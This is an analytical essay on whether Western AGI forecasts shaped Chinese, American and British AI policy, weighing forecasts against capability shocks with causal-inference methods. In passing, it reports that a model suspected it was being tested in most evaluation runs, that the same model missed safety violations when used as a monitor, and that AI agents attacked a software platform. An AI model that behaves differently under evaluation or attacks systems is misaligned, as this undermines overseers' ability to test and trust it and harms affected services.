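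The difference between 60% and 18% is large, but with roughly 20 items per essay, it is only about 12 items versus four. It may also reflect how the essays are written. A Chinese company is one of the main characters in *AI 2027*, whereas a translator can remove China from Amodei's essay by cutting a few passages.

A smaller study from April 2025 examined nine Chinese items about *AI 2027*, all from the first few days after its release. It said that writers had probably censored themselves to avoid losing their accounts. The 2026 study mostly agrees, because the originals are accessible and some Chinese writers discuss the rivalry openly, but it adds that readers may simply find new technology more interesting than geopolitics.

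The details of the cuts help to distinguish these explanations. Wall Street News kept Amodei's general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI and removed only the paragraph about the Party. This looks like caution, because an editor who found geopolitics dull would have dropped all of it. Other writers disguised sensitive material. One blogger called China "East Big", and another presented *AI 2027* as science fiction and then retold it faithfully, including the parts about Taiwan, to an audience of 24. None of this rules out an instruction from an editor or an official in a particular case.

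The 2025 study also found an error that shows how the coverage spread. Several Chinese items said *AI 2027* was 76 pages long, but it is 71. AI Era had put the wrong number in its headline less than a day after the release, and both The Paper, a state outlet, and the financial site Sina Finance ran the same article. The Paper's interest in *AI 2027* therefore amounted to reprinting a technology blog. If many of the 61 items in the later study are also based on a few summaries, the count overstates how many Chinese writers engaged with the essays themselves.

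The two studies give different impressions of the audience. In 2025 most posts had few views, with 105 for one video and 844 for another, but a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had already passed 155,000. Its participants were much less neutral than the press. Many objected to what they saw as anti-China bias, some suspected the forecasters were trying to influence American policy, and a few wanted Beijing to take a harder line against the United States.

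The 2025 study proposed using censorship as an indicator of official thinking. If China's leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, censors would probably block foreign forecasts about it, and an official line would appear. A year later, the essays had a larger audience and were still accessible, and the later study found no official line. This is only weak evidence that Beijing was not treating AGI as a race, because Chinese censors concentrate on material that could bring crowds onto the streets, and an essay about automated AI research is unlikely to do that.

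### How a foreign idea can reach a Chinese rule

To affect policy, an idea has to get from technology blogs to the people who draft rules. AI Frontiers suggests a route, based on the work of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) breaks a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements and traces each to its source, a method he calls reverse engineering. Each may have come from world events, from Party ideology, from debate among scholars, journalists and companies, or from the bureaucracy itself.

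*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) examines the origins of two sets of rules, one on recommendation algorithms and one on AI-generated media. The rules on recommendation algorithms include a clause about protecting workers, which is odd because the internet regulator that drafted them mainly polices online content. In September 2020, a Chinese magazine had described how delivery drivers ran red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms. The article, which drew on Chinese sociologists who had built on American research, caused a public outcry. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the clause. They were in a position to know, and the clause would probably not have existed otherwise, since it had so little to do with the regulator's usual work.

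In the second case, the evidence of influence is the term "deep synthesis." Officials had been planning to regulate "deepfakes" when the research arm of the technology company Tencent proposed this milder term in May 2020. Chinese state media had never used it before then, but it appeared in the title of the draft rules in January 2022. Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the rules.

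Almost every early Chinese state media article about deepfakes cited American research. But a Chinese face-swapping video that went viral in February 2019 did more to prompt legislators to act, and within two months they had proposed an amendment to the civil code.

If a Western AGI forecast had influenced a Chinese rule, it should have left similar traces. An unusual term or argument from the forecast would appear in state media and later in a draft, or the final version would contain a passage that the draft lacked. An adviser might also name the forecast. Regulators can consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation, and some of those experts advertise their role, so researchers can find people to ask. AI Frontiers does not name any rule that shows such traces of the four essays.

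The influence of Western warnings about catastrophe is easier to trace in China than that of Western forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media items to explain the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Chinese scientists had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. That November, China took part in the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. A group of well-connected Chinese experts then worked to create a Chinese counterpart.

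These experts founded the association as a counterpart to foreign institutes, so those institutes almost certainly changed what they built. The effect on Chinese policy is less clear. The association mainly represents China abroad and shows few signs of testing AI models itself. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely to have a place in international discussions.

Some of the concern also originated in China. In 2021, two years before the extinction statement, a government advisory committee called for AI always to remain under human control. Its chair was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who later helped to build the association. Oliver Guest, one of the three who studied the association, also supervised the AI Frontiers study, so the two studies are not quite independent in their view that Western safety ideas are readily taken up in China.

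### AGI in official documents

References to AGI in Chinese policy are hard to identify because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that writes both poems and computer code. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general in the sense of having many uses. English has separate terms for the two, and European law regulates general-purpose models without implying that they match people. A translator who picks the wrong term can make a subsidy for chatbots look like part of a race for superintelligence, or the reverse.

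| Date | Text | Reference to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | State Council opinions on the "AI+" initiative | None in the passages usually quoted, which are about using AI across the economy and government |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030 | "Explore pathways" towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* |
| March 2026 | Annual government work report | None |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference | None |

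The AI+ opinions set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The first is also the year in the title of *AI 2027*, but it is one of a series of planning dates and is not evidence that anyone in the State Council had read the scenario.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the most important text for the dispute over AGI. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of China specialists, shows more disagreement about one phrase in the Plan than about the importance of AI. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI" and calls it the closest the Plan gets to AGI.

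Qian (2026) argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this reading was safe for a similar phrase in 2017 but no longer is. The passage in the Plan later uses a separate term, "general-purpose large models", for other systems it promotes, so the drafters presumably meant something else by the first term. This is a good argument, but they could have meant systems more versatile than today's without meaning machines as capable as people.

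Comparing texts also gives a clue to the line's origin. The Plan mentions it alongside AI agents, robots, "swarm intelligence" and AI that handles images and sound as well as text. Qian matches several of these ideas to speeches by Chinese scientists. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University spoke about swarms of agents in a 2025 speech on AGI, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued in 2024 for combining general and specialised models, which the Plan also recommends. Another scientist, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense, act on and adjust to its physical and social surroundings.

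The Plan's line contains nothing like the self-accelerating AI research described in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Its distinctive features suggest that the scientists were its source, though they may well have read the Western essays.

Xi's speech is closer to the Western literature on risk. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) asks how people should get along with "thinking machines" and says governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Most of the speech was about economic growth, open-source AI and help for developing countries, to which Xi promised 5,000 training places. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the speech contains his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically.

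Arcesati doubts that Xi meant by "controllable" what Western safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy the word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, links the timing to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged behind, the safety of the underlying models seemed a distant concern to decision-makers in Beijing, who gave it little priority. By mid-2026 the models were approaching the frontier. Xi had already sharpened his tone on 8 July, when he told scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Western warnings may have supplied some of his vocabulary, but the improvement in Chinese models more easily explains why he used it that summer.

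### Two readings of Beijing's aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The government wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh has a stake in this argument because he also co-wrote the study that traces the race narrative to American companies.

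Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, examined many of the same policies and reached the opposite conclusion. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that the Party regards AGI as attainable and necessary, and that adoption and frontier research are parts of the same plan. He cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with state support; measures the city of Beijing adopted in 2023; competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia; and a Shanghai programme that divides AGI into subfields.

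Much of this evidence depends on the ambiguous term *tongyong*. The contest in Inner Mongolia was for "innovation application", so if *tongyong* means "general-purpose", the contest was an ordinary adoption scheme. The passages Johnson quotes from the AI+ opinions don't contain the term, and he acknowledges that the 2018 Xi speech he treats as a blueprint doesn't either. The Beijing institute is much better evidence, because its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI however the term is translated. But governments fund many research institutes whose goals aren't central to national strategy.

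The Five-Year Plan came out after both articles, so it is a fair test of their accounts. Johnson's reading implies that the Plan would mention AGI, and it probably does. But a top priority would probably also appear in the Plan's summary or that year's work report, and AGI is in neither. The Plan therefore supports the view that adoption comes first, though it also makes it harder to argue that Beijing has no interest in AGI. Qian's description of the leadership as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits the documents better than either earlier account.

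Qian warns that counting words can miss relevant developments. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its new code, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai had described a system that feeds its own experience back into training. Neither called this AGI or recursive self-improvement. Chinese labs could do much of what *AI 2027* describes while officials continued to write about productivity.

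On either view, the essays did not start a Chinese race to AGI. If Johnson is right, the goal of AGI goes back to a 2017 national plan, seven years before *Situational Awareness*, so none of the four essays can have created it. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, there is no Chinese race for the essays to have started. The essays could still have strengthened an existing interest after 2024, but no one has yet found a document or adviser to support that.

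### Could American forecasts start the race?

The critics fear that American forecasts of a race will lead Washington to act as if it were in one, and that Chinese leaders will respond with a crash programme they would not otherwise have started. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses part of this worry. According to Fortune (2025), it warned that a Manhattan Project for AGI could backfire, although one of its authors, Wang, had earlier urged Congress to worry about Chinese spending on AI.

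Interviews in China provide a little support. One Western visitor spent two weeks there and asked people what might make the country take AGI seriously. Most didn't know. One suggestion was that the quickest way would be a prominent project led by the American government, especially one that openly aimed at dominance. This was a guess, and nothing indicates that it came from somebody close to the leadership. Another visitor, in 2024, found academics and investors quietly confident that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and reported that national plans for the necessary data centres already existed. If that is correct, an American project would prompt less new effort from China.

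The American AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, came out in July 2025, days before that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, which gave observers a chance to see how China reacted. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference, and China released a plan for global AI governance (Geopolitechs, 2025). According to the news report *China calls for global AI cooperation*, Li did not name the United States but warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

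In public, China responded to talk of a race by calling for cooperation. This is only weak evidence against the self-fulfilling race. Governments don't design international organisations in a few days, so Li's proposal was almost certainly older than the American plan. A government that had decided to race in secret would also have strong reason to talk about cooperation.

The Five-Year Plan sounds more combative. In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa finds its military metaphors and its reference to "fierce international competition" strikingly similar to the language of the American plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the previous plan predates the main American chip controls, and that the new one emphasizes self-reliance far more. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer, connects the controls to China's efforts to get more out of its existing computing power.

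American policy has therefore probably changed Chinese policy already. But that contest is about chips, and the controls of October 2022 came before any of the four essays. As early as 2018, Xi was calling AI a way to seize the initiative in global technological competition. The forecasts came too late to start the rivalry and could at most turn it towards AGI.

The United States has also done little racing so far for the Chinese leadership to react to. Congress did not fund an AGI programme, and Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to win such a race would not keep loosening its controls on chip exports. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the American plan, *Winning the Race*, doubted that China was racing to build AGI. Qian quotes him as saying in December 2025 that China didn't strike him as "AGI-pilled".

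### How a researcher could detect it

To show that a forecast had fulfilled itself, a researcher would need evidence that it changed an American decision, that Chinese leaders noticed the decision, and that they then did something they would not have done otherwise. In most earlier American cases, the evidence has not shown the first of these. The last two require evidence from China, and counting speeches would not be enough, because leaders can change what they say without changing their budgets.

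One approach is to compare Chinese research funding before and after a prominent American announcement, using another technology as a control. Brain–computer interfaces could serve as the control, because the Plan also favours them but they attract much less American rhetoric about a race. In a hypothetical example, the share of a ministry's calls for research proposals that mention human-level AI rises from 2% before the announcement to 8% a year later, while the share that mention brain–computer interfaces rises from 2% to 5%. General enthusiasm for new technology would then account for three points of the increase for AI, and the other three could be due to the announcement. The researcher would have to read each call instead of searching for *tongyong*, and avoid announcements that coincided with the release of a major new model.

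Trump's decision in autumn 2026 to rename AI "super intelligence" and set up a force with that name looks ideal to study except for its timing. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast episode recorded shortly before the decision, mentions Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September and the first dedicated talks on AI between the two governments. Chinese officials who wanted the talks to succeed had a reason to keep quiet about any alarm they felt.

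Repeated interviews would help with this. A researcher could ask the same Chinese advisers every six months how soon they expect AGI and what their government should do about it, without mentioning the United States, and see whether they bring up American announcements. The most convincing evidence would be an adviser who helped draft a Chinese AGI programme saying that an American one was the reason for it, similar to the evidence Sheehan found for the delivery drivers. The researcher would still have to show that a forecast, rather than the chip controls or a new model, had led Washington to start its programme.

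## Separating the forecasts from the AI advances that came with them

In nearly every case so far, a new AI model could have led to the same decision without any forecast. The standard methods for separating two causes that arrive together all need occasions when only one is present, and there have been few such occasions since 2020.

### Six years of dates

For each of twelve policy steps, the table lists the most recent major forecast or warning and the most recent capability shock before it. The last column shows whether both fell within the six months before the step.

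| Policy step | Forecast or warning | Capability shock | Both within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021: a US commission calls for chip controls and more military AI | Cotra's draft, September 2020 | GPT-3, June 2020 | No |
| October 2022: American chip export controls | AI Impacts survey, August 2022 | GPT-3, June 2020 | No |
| June 2023: Britain announces the Bletchley summit | Statement on extinction, May 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Yes |
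| October 2023: Biden's executive order | Statement on extinction, May 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | No |
| November 2024: a US commission proposes an AGI programme | *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Yes |
| January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order | *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | OpenAI's o3, announced December 2024 | No |
| July 2025: American AI Action Plan | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | o3, released April 2025 | Yes |
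| June 2026: American order on early access to models | AI Futures Project update, April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Yes |
| September 2026: Britain plans an AI rulebook for the G20 | Hubinger's odds of extinction, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes |
| November 2026: California proposes a power to shut AI down | AI Futures Project update, November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes |
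| November 2026: Britain's prime minister warns of self-improving AI | AI Futures Project update, November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes |
| December 2026: two new bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models | AI Futures Project update, November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes |

The answer is yes in eight of the twelve cases, including all six since the summer of 2025. The count depends on what qualifies as a shock. Including the image generators of 2022 would change the entry for the export controls to yes.

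A yes in the most recent rows means almost nothing, because anything a government does now, for whatever reason, will come within six months of both a forecast and a major model release. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said they planned to revise their forecasts every quarter, and AI companies release major models about as often.

A shorter window would help only so much, because several major events can fall within a single month. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its plan to delay superintelligence, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and Britain got a new prime minister. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also asked the American government that month for tools to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

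An AI advance and a policy change can happen on the same day without being related. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's party had promised the revocation months earlier, so R1 did not cause it.

### How one advance moves both

AI advances move both forecasts and policy. A forecast may also move policy itself, and that is the link a researcher wants to measure.

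The effect of AI advances on forecasts is easy to document because forecasters explain their revisions. In April 2026, Kokotajlo revised his median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues cited the results of newly tested models among their reasons, and he had been particularly impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

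In November the cause was a single METR report, based on 11 weeks of studying Anthropic with access to its internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

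In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Five days after METR published, they all thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's report also changed the political mood. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* on 20 November that the report had sparked unprecedented fear of an AI catastrophe. California's governor proposed emergency shutdowns that week, and Representative Lori Trahan revised a federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. A researcher who didn't know about METR's report would see a famous forecast on 10 November and a rush of proposals about ten days later, and could easily conclude that the forecast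 had prompted them.

A researcher who takes stated reasons at face value could also make the opposite mistake and credit AI incidents with influence that forecasts had. In September a coalition asked the leaders of the Senate for binding safety standards. Its members included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, which had warned about catastrophe for years. The coalition's letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), instead cited that summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Forecasts may have convinced some of the signatories long before, but an incident is an easier argument to put to a senator.

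### Comparing offices that received a forecast with offices that did not

Offices that never received a forecast can serve as a control group for those that did, just as another technology can serve as a control for Chinese spending on AI. For example, a think tank might send a forecast to some legislators' offices in the same month that a startling new model comes out. A year later, a researcher could count how many offices in each group mention AGI in their public statements.

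| Offices | Mentioned AGI before | Mentioned AGI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the forecast | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Did not receive it | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

Offices with the forecast rose by 30 points, but offices without the forecast also rose by 20, presumably because of the new model and the news about it. Subtracting those 20 points leaves 10 for the forecast. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that without the forecast, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

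That assumption fails if interested offices sought the forecast out. Suppose that offices with an AI specialist go from 10% to 50% that year, whatever they receive, and offices without one go from 10% to 20%. Specialists like reading forecasts, so two-thirds of the offices that got this one have a specialist, compared with one-third of the others. The results are:

Received it: ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 20% = 40%

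Did not: ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 20% = 30%

These figures are the same as those in the table, even though the forecast had no effect. The researcher could not have seen the problem in the earlier data, because both groups started at 10%.

The 10-point estimate can also be too low. If staff in the offices that received the forecast talked about it with staff in the others, some of the control group's 20 points came from the forecast too. If five of those points did, the full effect was 15 points.

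A researcher who knows which offices have AI specialists can compare offices that are alike in that respect. But an office can also be interested in AI for reasons that nobody records, such as a legislator's daughter working at an AI company. The only general solution is to choose at random who receives the forecast.

### Experiments that randomise exposure

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it does now or emphasised its benefits.

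The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, which worried them much more throughout. This counts against the common complaint that risk forecasts distract from the damage AI already does. Because the headlines were randomly assigned, neither a new model nor a prior interest in AI can explain the difference between the groups.

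The survey results may not carry over to officials. Respondents read a few headlines and give an opinion that has no consequences for them, while a minister hears from advisers and lobbyists on the subject for months and has to consider the budget and the party before acting. The minister may also have seen so many warnings about AI that another one makes little difference.

An experiment on a different subject shows that officials can respond to research. Jonas Hjort and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about studies of reminder letters for taxpayers. This raised the probability that their municipality would adopt the letters by 10 percentage points. But reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor knows what to do with the finding. It is less clear what an official should do with a forecast that AGI will arrive in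 2030, so the forecast would probably have a smaller effect on decisions.

Sample size is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40% at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 350 offices in each group, or 700 in total. Britain's House of Commons has only 650 members. Many of them also talk to each other, which would make any difference between the groups less clear.

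### Where forecasts and advances came apart

Without random assignment, a researcher can look for times when forecasts and AI advances happened to come separately. The simplest cases are decisions made before a major advance. For example, ChatGPT can't explain the export controls of October 2022 because it was released that November.

However, officials can learn about a model before its public release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and let selected outsiders test it long before its release in March 2023. According to a German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has told the government that companies use their most capable models internally for months before anyone outside has access. An official with good contacts can therefore react to an advance that the public hasn't heard of, though there is no evidence that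 this happened with the export controls.

Content found only in a forecast is better evidence of its influence, but once the forecast comes true, people can get the same content from events. The idea that AI would soon speed up AI research was once a distinctive feature of *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. By January 2026, a think-tank report, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), described leading companies as having started to use AI this way. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) noted that in November OpenAI gave its GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating for self-improvement, a first for a released model.

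Trahan's revised bill includes a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. This clause resembles Aschenbrenner's essay, but in November 2026 the drafters could have taken it from an AI company's documents, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of the essay's influence than it would have been in 2024.

Comparing countries would be useful if they had seen the same models but different forecasts. But forecasts spread between countries very quickly. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about Kokotajlo's change of mind, reported the November update, including METR's figures, less than two days after it came out. Access to models, however, can differ between countries. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* mentions that the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Fable, an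 Anthropic model. A researcher who compared countries in 2026 might therefore find the same forecasts but different models, which is the opposite of what the test requires.

Countries that saw the same news also reacted at different speeds. In early September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents and the release of GPT-6 Astra, Congress was doing little about AI. Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was still in recess. Britain announced its G20 plan less than three weeks later. The legislative calendar accounts for some of the difference, and it is unrelated to either forecasts or models.

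### The second half of 2025

The best opportunity to separate the effects of forecasts from those of AI advances came in 2025, when forecasters moved their dates later while models kept improving. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, reports that early in the year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 had convinced many people that AGI was close. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the second half of the year, expected dates became even later than they had been before reasoning models appeared. This was partly because training such models by trial and error was inefficient and they couldn't keep learning on the job.

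In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared results from 2025 with their scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% when more data came in.

Governments should have lost some urgency that autumn if forecasts drive policy, and carried on as before if only advances do. The record is mixed. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November, and ARIA changed its plans because models were better than expected. Neither suggests that the later forecast dates had reduced urgency. In December, Trump announced licences to sell more powerful chips to China, which would fit a loss of urgency, but Nvidia's lobbying explains it at least as well.

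This is weak evidence that forecasts do not change policy within a few months. It does little to rule out slower effects, because governments take longer than half a year to prepare most laws.

Disappointing AI progress is also a source of confounding. It led forecasters to move their dates later, and officials who had tried the same models could have been disappointed too. If governments had relaxed, a researcher would still not have known whether the forecasts were the reason.

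Models and forecasts diverged only temporarily. By November 2026, all the *AI 2027* authors expected AI to beat the top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028, according to Way Into AI.

### Ready documents and open windows

Forecasts and AI advances can also shape policy together. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policy as the meeting of three streams that mostly run separately: pressing problems, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally a crisis or a new government briefly opens a "policy window", and people with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem.

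Some AI safety specialists plan for this. Whittlestone advises colleagues to draft blueprints for regulation that has no chance of passing today, so that the blueprints are ready when an incident or a stunning new capability makes politicians want to act. On this view, a document that seems to have had no influence for two years may still influence policy after such an event.

A document can also affect how people interpret a shock. With R1, a Chinese company came close to the best American models, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Someone could equally have concluded that advanced AI would soon be cheap enough for anybody to build, and that governments needed to agree on safety rules. But people in Washington already saw AI as a race with China, and R1 fitted that view. The view probably affected the reaction, though nobody can test how people would have reacted in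 January 2025 without it.

The bills of late 2026 look like Kingdon's pattern. Congress did little in early September despite a run of alarming incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by 4 December there were three serious bills on advanced AI, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Bills this detailed usually take more than three months to develop from scratch. However, METR's report, the new forecasts and the congressional elections all came between those dates, so the policy window may have had several causes.

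When a shock and a document were both needed, there is no single answer to how much credit each deserves. Suppose a ministry's chance of creating an AI regulator depends on the two as follows.

| | No document | Document ready |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 5% | 10% |
| Shock | 20% | 65% |

Together, the shock and the document raise the chance by 60 points, from 5% to 65%. The researcher can correctly divide those points in two ways. If the researcher adds the shock first, the shock contributes 15 points and the document 45. If the researcher adds the document first, the document contributes 5 points and the shock 55.

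Removing each cause in turn doesn't divide the credit either. Without the document the effect is 45 points smaller, and without the shock it is 55 points smaller, which makes 100 points of credit for a 60-point effect. Averaging over the two orders in which the causes could be added gives the shock 35 points and the document 25. This split, which economists call the Shapley value, is a fair convention rather than a fact about the ministry.

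Before anyone knows whether a shock will come, a funder can estimate how much paying for the document would raise the chance of a regulator. If a shock is 80% likely, and the document would raise that chance by 45 percentage points with a shock and 5 without one, the expected increase is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 5, or 37 points. This estimate accounts for the shock without requiring the funder to divide credit between the shock and the document.

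### The British prime minister's warning

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He said humans must always keep control of AI, promised to seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Twenty days earlier, Kokotajlo's team had published its forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027, which makes the forecast an obvious possible influence on his remarks.

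Burnham's initial attitude to AI is well documented. Shortly before Burnham took office in the week of 23 July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), Manthorpe spoke to several sources and reported that AI was not a priority for Burnham. Manthorpe also asked whether this attitude would survive an AI shock. It changed within the next five months, but a great deal happened in that time, and new prime ministers change policies for many reasons.

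By early September Burnham had heard at least one risk forecast, when an opposition leader asked him in Parliament about the odds of extinction that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just published. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also be a source of solutions. He had already given his AI safety minister a seat at the Cabinet table, and there is no sign that the forecast changed his mind.

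*UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported the G20 plan on 23 September. METR's report and the new forecast both came out in November, so neither can have caused the plan. At most they could have changed what Burnham wanted the agreement to cover, or how urgently he spoke about it.

Burnham attributed his November warning to recent conversations with AISI and the heads of AI labs, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before. The announcement does not mention any published forecast. In Parliament he quoted a letter from AISI, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

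AISI's evidence came mostly from inside the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of it. Anthropic had said AI led 26% of its research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. In AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. When AISI had Astra check records of another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known safety violations.

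According to ai-monitor, the letter also used METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Kokotajlo's team had revised its forecast because of the same estimate. The estimate therefore reached the forecasters and the prime minister separately, which is enough to explain why the forecast and the speech came so close together. Burnham also gave no date for self-improving AI in the reported remarks, though a date was the main new feature of the forecast.

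AISI's letter is itself a risk forecast, though a cautious one. AISI wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that it was "highly uncertain" about this. AISI's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The evidence that any forecast influenced Burnham therefore reaches the third level, a stated reason, but the evidence that Kokotajlo's forecast did so does not even reach the level of exposure.

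The dates cast some doubt on how much the letter itself influenced the government's decision. According to its web page, AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) was written on 29 November and went online the next day, ten minutes after Burnham's announcement. A government needs more than a day to plan a Cabinet committee and an international compact, so AISI had probably briefed him earlier. The letter may have mainly explained a decision he had already made.

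The main rival explanation is a cyberattack the previous week, in which attackers, probably with the help of AI, forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attacks convincingly explain the reviews of government cyber defences that he announced on the same day, but not why he talked about AI building its own successors.

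That part of the warning most likely came from AISI and the labs, but it would probably have been there even if any one source had been missing. AISI had the companies' figures and its own tests as well as METR's estimate, and Burnham would still have spoken to Amodei and Hassabis without AISI's letter.

The older forecasts may have contributed more than the new one, though more slowly. AISI grew out of a taskforce that Britain set up in 2023, when warnings about extreme risks were in the news, and an institute created to study such risks will look for signs of self-improvement. The British statistician I. J. Good described how self-improvement could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, long before there were models to test for it.
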